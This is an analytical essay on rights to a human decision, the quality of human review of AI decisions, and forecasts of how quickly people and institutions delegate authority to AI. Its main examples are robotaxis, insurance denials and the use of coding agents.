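*The right to human decision* describes three forms that proposals for such a right take. People could contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, opt out of AI beforehand, or have machines excluded from certain decisions. A right to contest doesn't specify how much better than humans AI must be. A right to opt out lets each person decide that for themselves, while exclusion rules out AI however much better it is.

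*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) considers four arguments for a right to have a human, not a machine, make government decisions about individuals. The arguments concern accuracy, people's interest in taking part and being given reasons, individual consideration, and wider effects on society. Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right, and that people should usually have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He adds that humans shape machine decisions when they design the system, so the dispute is mostly about when humans take part rather than whether they do.

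Huq would still not use machines where there is nothing measurable to predict, or for ethical and morally charged judgments. Requiring a machine to be more accurate than people makes no sense in those cases because there is no error rate to reduce. The Virginia judges' leniency toward young offenders was a judgment of this kind. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court set a similar limit when it held that a risk score may not determine whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

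In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV said that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He also urged governments to move toward banning lethal autonomous weapons. Oversight could mean anything from deciding each case to being able to shut a system down, so his statement doesn't clearly rule out driverless taxis.

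British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call in November for humans to "always retain control over AI systems" was mainly about AI that improves itself without human direction, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) shows. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. A country could sign it and still let software make individual decisions, such as diagnosing patients.

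The main objection to requiring a human decision is that people can die as a result. If only eye doctors could check for diabetic eye disease, many patients who skip the appointment would go undiagnosed, and if only people could drive, the crashes that Waymo avoids would return. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective algorithm for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city returned to human judgment under community pressure and found far fewer defective pipes. Requiring a human can also be unfair, since doctors' biases can make them worse than algorithms at diagnosing disease in some groups of patients. Some legal scholars therefore want people to have a right to demand AI when it does better.

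This objection is strong where everyone agrees on what counts as an error, but much weaker for punishment or killing. In August 2026, the heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross called the autonomous targeting of people a "moral red line". Someone who agrees with them would not change their mind if they learned that an autonomous weapon hit fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

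A right to opt out, like the wish for control, is easier to defend for a patient, who bears most of the risk, than for a driver, who also endangers others.

A right to contest decisions can create errors as well as correct them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal low grades their children deserved. Suppose 40 families appeal, 10 with good reason. If a reviewer raises all 10 of those grades and 15 of the other 30, the appeals have fixed 10 mistakes and made 15.

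### When reviewers almost always agree

Many of these rules depend on a human reviewer. Since people and AI together often do worse than the AI alone, the main reason for review is to catch rare, serious mistakes.

A reviewer who changes 2 decisions in every 100 can correct at most 2 mistakes, so if the AI makes 5 mistakes in those 100, at least 3 get through. But if the AI makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions, a good reviewer will agree with it 99.9% of the time, almost as often as one who approves everything without looking, so the rate of agreement alone is not enough to distinguish them.

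ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each after software had flagged it. Cigna disputed the account. A licensed doctor had signed each denial, so a law that only requires a doctor's decision would do little to stop this unless regulators also checked how the doctors decided, including how long they took.

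The right to appeal helps those who use it. In 2023, patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of America's public insurance for older people, appealed fewer than 12% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, according to KFF. People probably appeal when their case is strong, so most of the other refusals may have been correct, but some patients with good cases must have given up.

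European data protection regulators say that a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. But there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of a review, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability*.

Regulators could test directly whether human reviewers catch AI errors. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. A hospital or insurer could similarly plant wrong AI recommendations among real ones, as long as someone removed them before they affected a patient. One proposal would require government agencies to provide evidence that human oversight works, and to get public approval, before adopting an algorithm. If reviewers caught hardly any planted errors, the agency would have to justify the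 algorithm by how accurate it is without them.

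## Forecasts of how fast authority will pass to AI

Where the law lets an AI system act alone, people and institutions still have to choose to use it. How quickly they do depends on how many already consider it good enough and how many of those can get it.

### From required advantages to an adoption curve

People differ in the advantage they require, so at any date the possible delegators are the people whose requirement the AI already meets. If *F*(*a*) is the share of people who would accept a system that makes a fraction *a* fewer errors than humans, then

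share who delegate = *F*(*a*) × share of those people who can get the system

The last term covers supply, price and permission. *F*(*a*) rises as the AI improves, and plotting the result against time gives an adoption curve.

Surveys give a rough *F* for driving. In Shariff and colleagues' first survey, 11% of Americans would ride in a car that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents. Bonnefon reports that people who thought they were 10% to 50% safer than average wanted a car that was 50% safer, while people who thought they were 70% to 95% safer wanted one that avoided around 90% of accidents. The median respondent claimed to be 66% safer than average, so roughly half should accept a car that avoids 82% of accidents, which is Waymo's figure for injury crashes. The table's shares for 50% and 95% are guesses to fill in the curve.

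| Accidents avoided | Share of people who would ride |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 82% | 50% |
| 95% | 85% |

Improving the car from preventing 10% of accidents to preventing 50% wins over only 14% of people, while the smaller improvement from 82% to 95% wins over 35%. If most people's requirements really lie near the top of the scale, demand can stay low through years of improvement and then rise quickly.

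In Los Angeles County, 28% of people had used a service like Uber or Lyft in the past year, according to the USC Schaeffer Center. If half of them would accept a driverless car, 14% of residents are possible riders. Waymo's safety advantage in Los Angeles is smaller, at 65% fewer injury crashes, which lowers the estimate to about 10% on this curve. Only 5% had ridden in a driverless car. Limited coverage and people not knowing the safety record could explain the difference.

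Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that Americans take about 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day. Waymo provides half a million rides a week, about 0.5% of the total. At its current 18 rides a day per car, serving half of all ride-hailing trips would take roughly 380,000 cars, and Waymo has about 4,000. For the next few years, the number of cars companies can put on the road is probably a better guide to how much people will use driverless cars than the level of safety they ask for.

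### What forecasters expect

Murphy and colleagues' panel has 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In mid-2025 it asked what percentage of American ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2027 and 2030. The starting share was an estimated 0.27%. The institute counted only cars that need no human intervention while driving themselves, even if they can do so only in certain places or conditions.

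| Median forecast | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% |
| Public | 5% | 12% |

This question is about delegation, but most of the panel's other questions on AI use are not. For example, the median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

The experts were very unsure about the rides. When Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' forecasts for 2030, the middle half of the distribution ran from 7% to 46%. Slightly more than half of the variation came from the experts' own uncertainty, and the rest from disagreement among them.

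Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who co-wrote the panel's paper, explains his lower figure for 2027 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He assumed that the share would roughly double each year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies have to expand city by city and deal with one regulation after another. He says one thing that could prove him wrong is an accident followed by a regulatory backlash. One year without growth would halve his 2030 figure to about 9%, close to the superforecasters' median.

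Goldman Sachs also expects a share of about 8% in 2030, with about 35,000 robotaxis on American roads.

### How the forecasts have done

Waymo's share has grown much more slowly than the experts' median implied. FutureSearch reports that Waymo's weekly driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter of 2026 to 6 million by November 24, although the company still described its rides as "over half a million" a week. If each ride still takes about 8 miles of driving, including empty miles, 6 million miles would mean 750,000 rides. These two ride counts put Waymo's share between 0.5% and 0.8%.

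If each car gives 18 rides a day, reaching 7% would take about 53,000 cars and reaching 2% would take about 15,000. Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. The experts' median of 7% is almost certainly too high unless another company, such as Tesla, expands extremely fast. The superforecasters' 2% is still possible, but Waymo would have to keep to its plan and find riders for the new cars.

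One panelist extrapolated Waymo's growth to 3,500 cars in 2026 and 8,200 by the end of 2027. The fleet is ahead of that forecast, with about 4,000 cars in early November 2026 by Sacra's count. But the panelist also assumed that each car would give about 24 rides a day, a third more than Waymo's cars give now.

Older forecasts did much worse. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis within a year, according to UC Davis' *Are We Ready for Driverless Cars?* The research group RethinkX predicted that the number of American passenger vehicles would fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030, and that self-driving electric cars in ride services would make up 60% of the total, according to Electric Cars Report (2017). A drop that large would now require most Americans to give up their cars within four years. More cautious forecasts have done better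 so far. S&P Global Mobility predicted in 2023 that self-driving technology would not be in widespread use for at least a decade.

Forecasts of what AI can do, by contrast, have tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three well-known AI tests. The institute's panel made a similar mistake in spring 2026, when it forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, the research organization METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*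 (2026).

A developer can release a better model to everyone at once, but a robotaxi company has to buy, equip and maintain every extra car. Fast progress on tests is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will drive most taxis. It may be a better guide to how soon people will let software act for them on a computer.

### Why authority may pass slowly

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing a method, building products on it and getting people to use them are separate steps. Even if the first two speed up, the third is limited by how fast people and organizations can adapt. They expect adoption to be especially slow in safety-critical fields, where a system that does well in tests can fail in use. Their example is a tool from the medical records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction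 to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and produced many false alarms.

A doctor who knows that history will believe less of what a vendor claims (a low *w*). The doctor's trust changes only as evidence from real use accumulates, and a cautious hospital produces that evidence slowly.

Recent industry forecasts also point to slow change. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) forecasts large numbers of robotaxis in only 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035, mostly in China and the United States, and predicts that Europe will remain cautious until at least 2030. It reports that the high costs of software, infrastructure and expansion are slowing companies down. McKinsey's *Where to next?*, a survey of industry leaders, found that they expect adoption to take longer than they previously thought.

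Public opinion could further slow the transfer of authority to AI. Koopman's *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. Suppose robotaxis have 10 crashes for every 100 by human drivers, but an ordinary driver would have avoided 4 of those 10. On Koopman's view, the public will remember the 4 and ignore the 90 that never happened. Cutting the 10 to 8 would then win over hardly anyone unless the 2 crashes removed were among those 4. This is plausible for crashes that look absurd, like the one in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. But Waymo's ridership has so far kept growing despite robotaxi crashes that began with a human driver's mistake.

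### Why authority may pass quickly

Competition gives companies a reason to expand before they make money. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion, $13 billion of it from its parent, Alphabet, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Waymo was then giving rides in six American metropolitan areas, and Waymo (2026) said it was preparing to add more than 20 cities. By November it was in 14 cities, by Sacra's count.

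Competition can also set a company back. The Autopian's *How Much Safer Do We Need Cars To Be Than Drivers* describes why John Krafcik, former chief executive of Cruise's rival Waymo, thinks General Motors gave up on Cruise after forecasting billions in revenue. In his view, Cruise set its safety targets too low in the race to sell rides, and raising them later would have cost too much. At least one former Cruise executive agrees with him.

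Price has so far done less to speed up the use of robotaxis than optimists hoped. Several optimists expected use to accelerate once a ride cost less than one with a human driver, but one of the panel's more pessimistic forecasters wrote in 2025 that Waymo rides cost 30% to 40% more than Uber and Lyft rides. In some other areas AI is already the cheaper option, such as when people take health questions to chatbots.

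Ordinary users can hand authority to AI faster than institutions can because they don't need anyone's permission. The best data on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn this off and let it work unsupervised. That is delegation in the strict sense, though a coding agent's mistakes are usually easier to undo than a doctor's.

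The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints a study by Anthropic, shows that people approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, full automatic approval rises from about 20% of use among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with 750 or more. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from checking each step in advance to watching for trouble.

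The longest stretches of uninterrupted work by the agent also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was steady and didn't jump with each new model, which suggests that people were becoming more willing to let the agent run, not only that the software improved. The typical stretch remained about 45 seconds, so most people still delegated very little at a time.

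These users regularly see the agent make mistakes, yet they give it more freedom, the opposite of what Dietvorst's participants did after seeing an algorithm err. One reason may be that programmers can test the agent's work and undo it. Another may be that people who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group consists largely of people who like it. Anthropic concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle, but it sells the agent and benefits when people use it more.

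The habit is spreading to many more people. In a later study, Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people and found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

Both sides can be right, because they mostly describe different decisions. Authority can pass quickly when one person can delegate a task to software and fix its mistakes, but it passes slowly when someone else must license the system, buy equipment for it or pay for the harm it causes. A patient can quickly come to rely on a chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor, even though medicine as a field hands over authority slowly.

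### What waiting would cost

RAND's 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimates how the number of road deaths depends on when self-driving cars reach the public. It compares allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Its model calculates road deaths for each year with and without the cars.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares 500 scenarios that vary how quickly people switch to autonomous cars, how quickly those cars improve, how much more people drive, and whether ordinary cars also become safer. Allowing autonomous cars early saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the short term in most. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the difference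 at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

| | Allowed at 10% safer | Allowed when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars about 90% safer | By 2035 | From the start |
| Cars drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the model, early release saves more lives mainly because it starts the slow replacement of human drivers sooner and because the cars learn from the miles they drive. The early cars' own safety advantage adds little. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that level, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers and drive 5% of the miles would prevent about 185 deaths a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would prevent nearly 27,000.

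According to RAND's documentation, the user of its model chooses how fast the cars spread, so the model does not predict whether people will ride. Shariff and colleagues doubt that cars only 10% safer than human drivers would spread widely. If such cars drove 11% of all miles, in line with the adoption curve above, they would prevent only about 400 deaths a year, so the direct loss from people refusing them would be small. More people would accept the cars as they improved.

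Refusing driverless cars would lead to many more deaths if it kept the cars from improving. Waymo's history suggests that they can improve without mass use. Its present safety record comes from 271 million driverless miles, while Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year. This weakens the argument for selling cars that are barely better than human drivers, but it doesn't support banning driverless cars until they are nearly perfect, because Waymo collected most of its evidence by carrying passengers.

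Kalra had reservations about the 10% policy. She warned that a backlash against one crash could stop the whole industry and lead to the most deaths of all, and she thought the right time for release was probably between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that her spouse had co-founded the self-driving company Nuro and had worked on Google's driverless cars, and said that this had not influenced the research.
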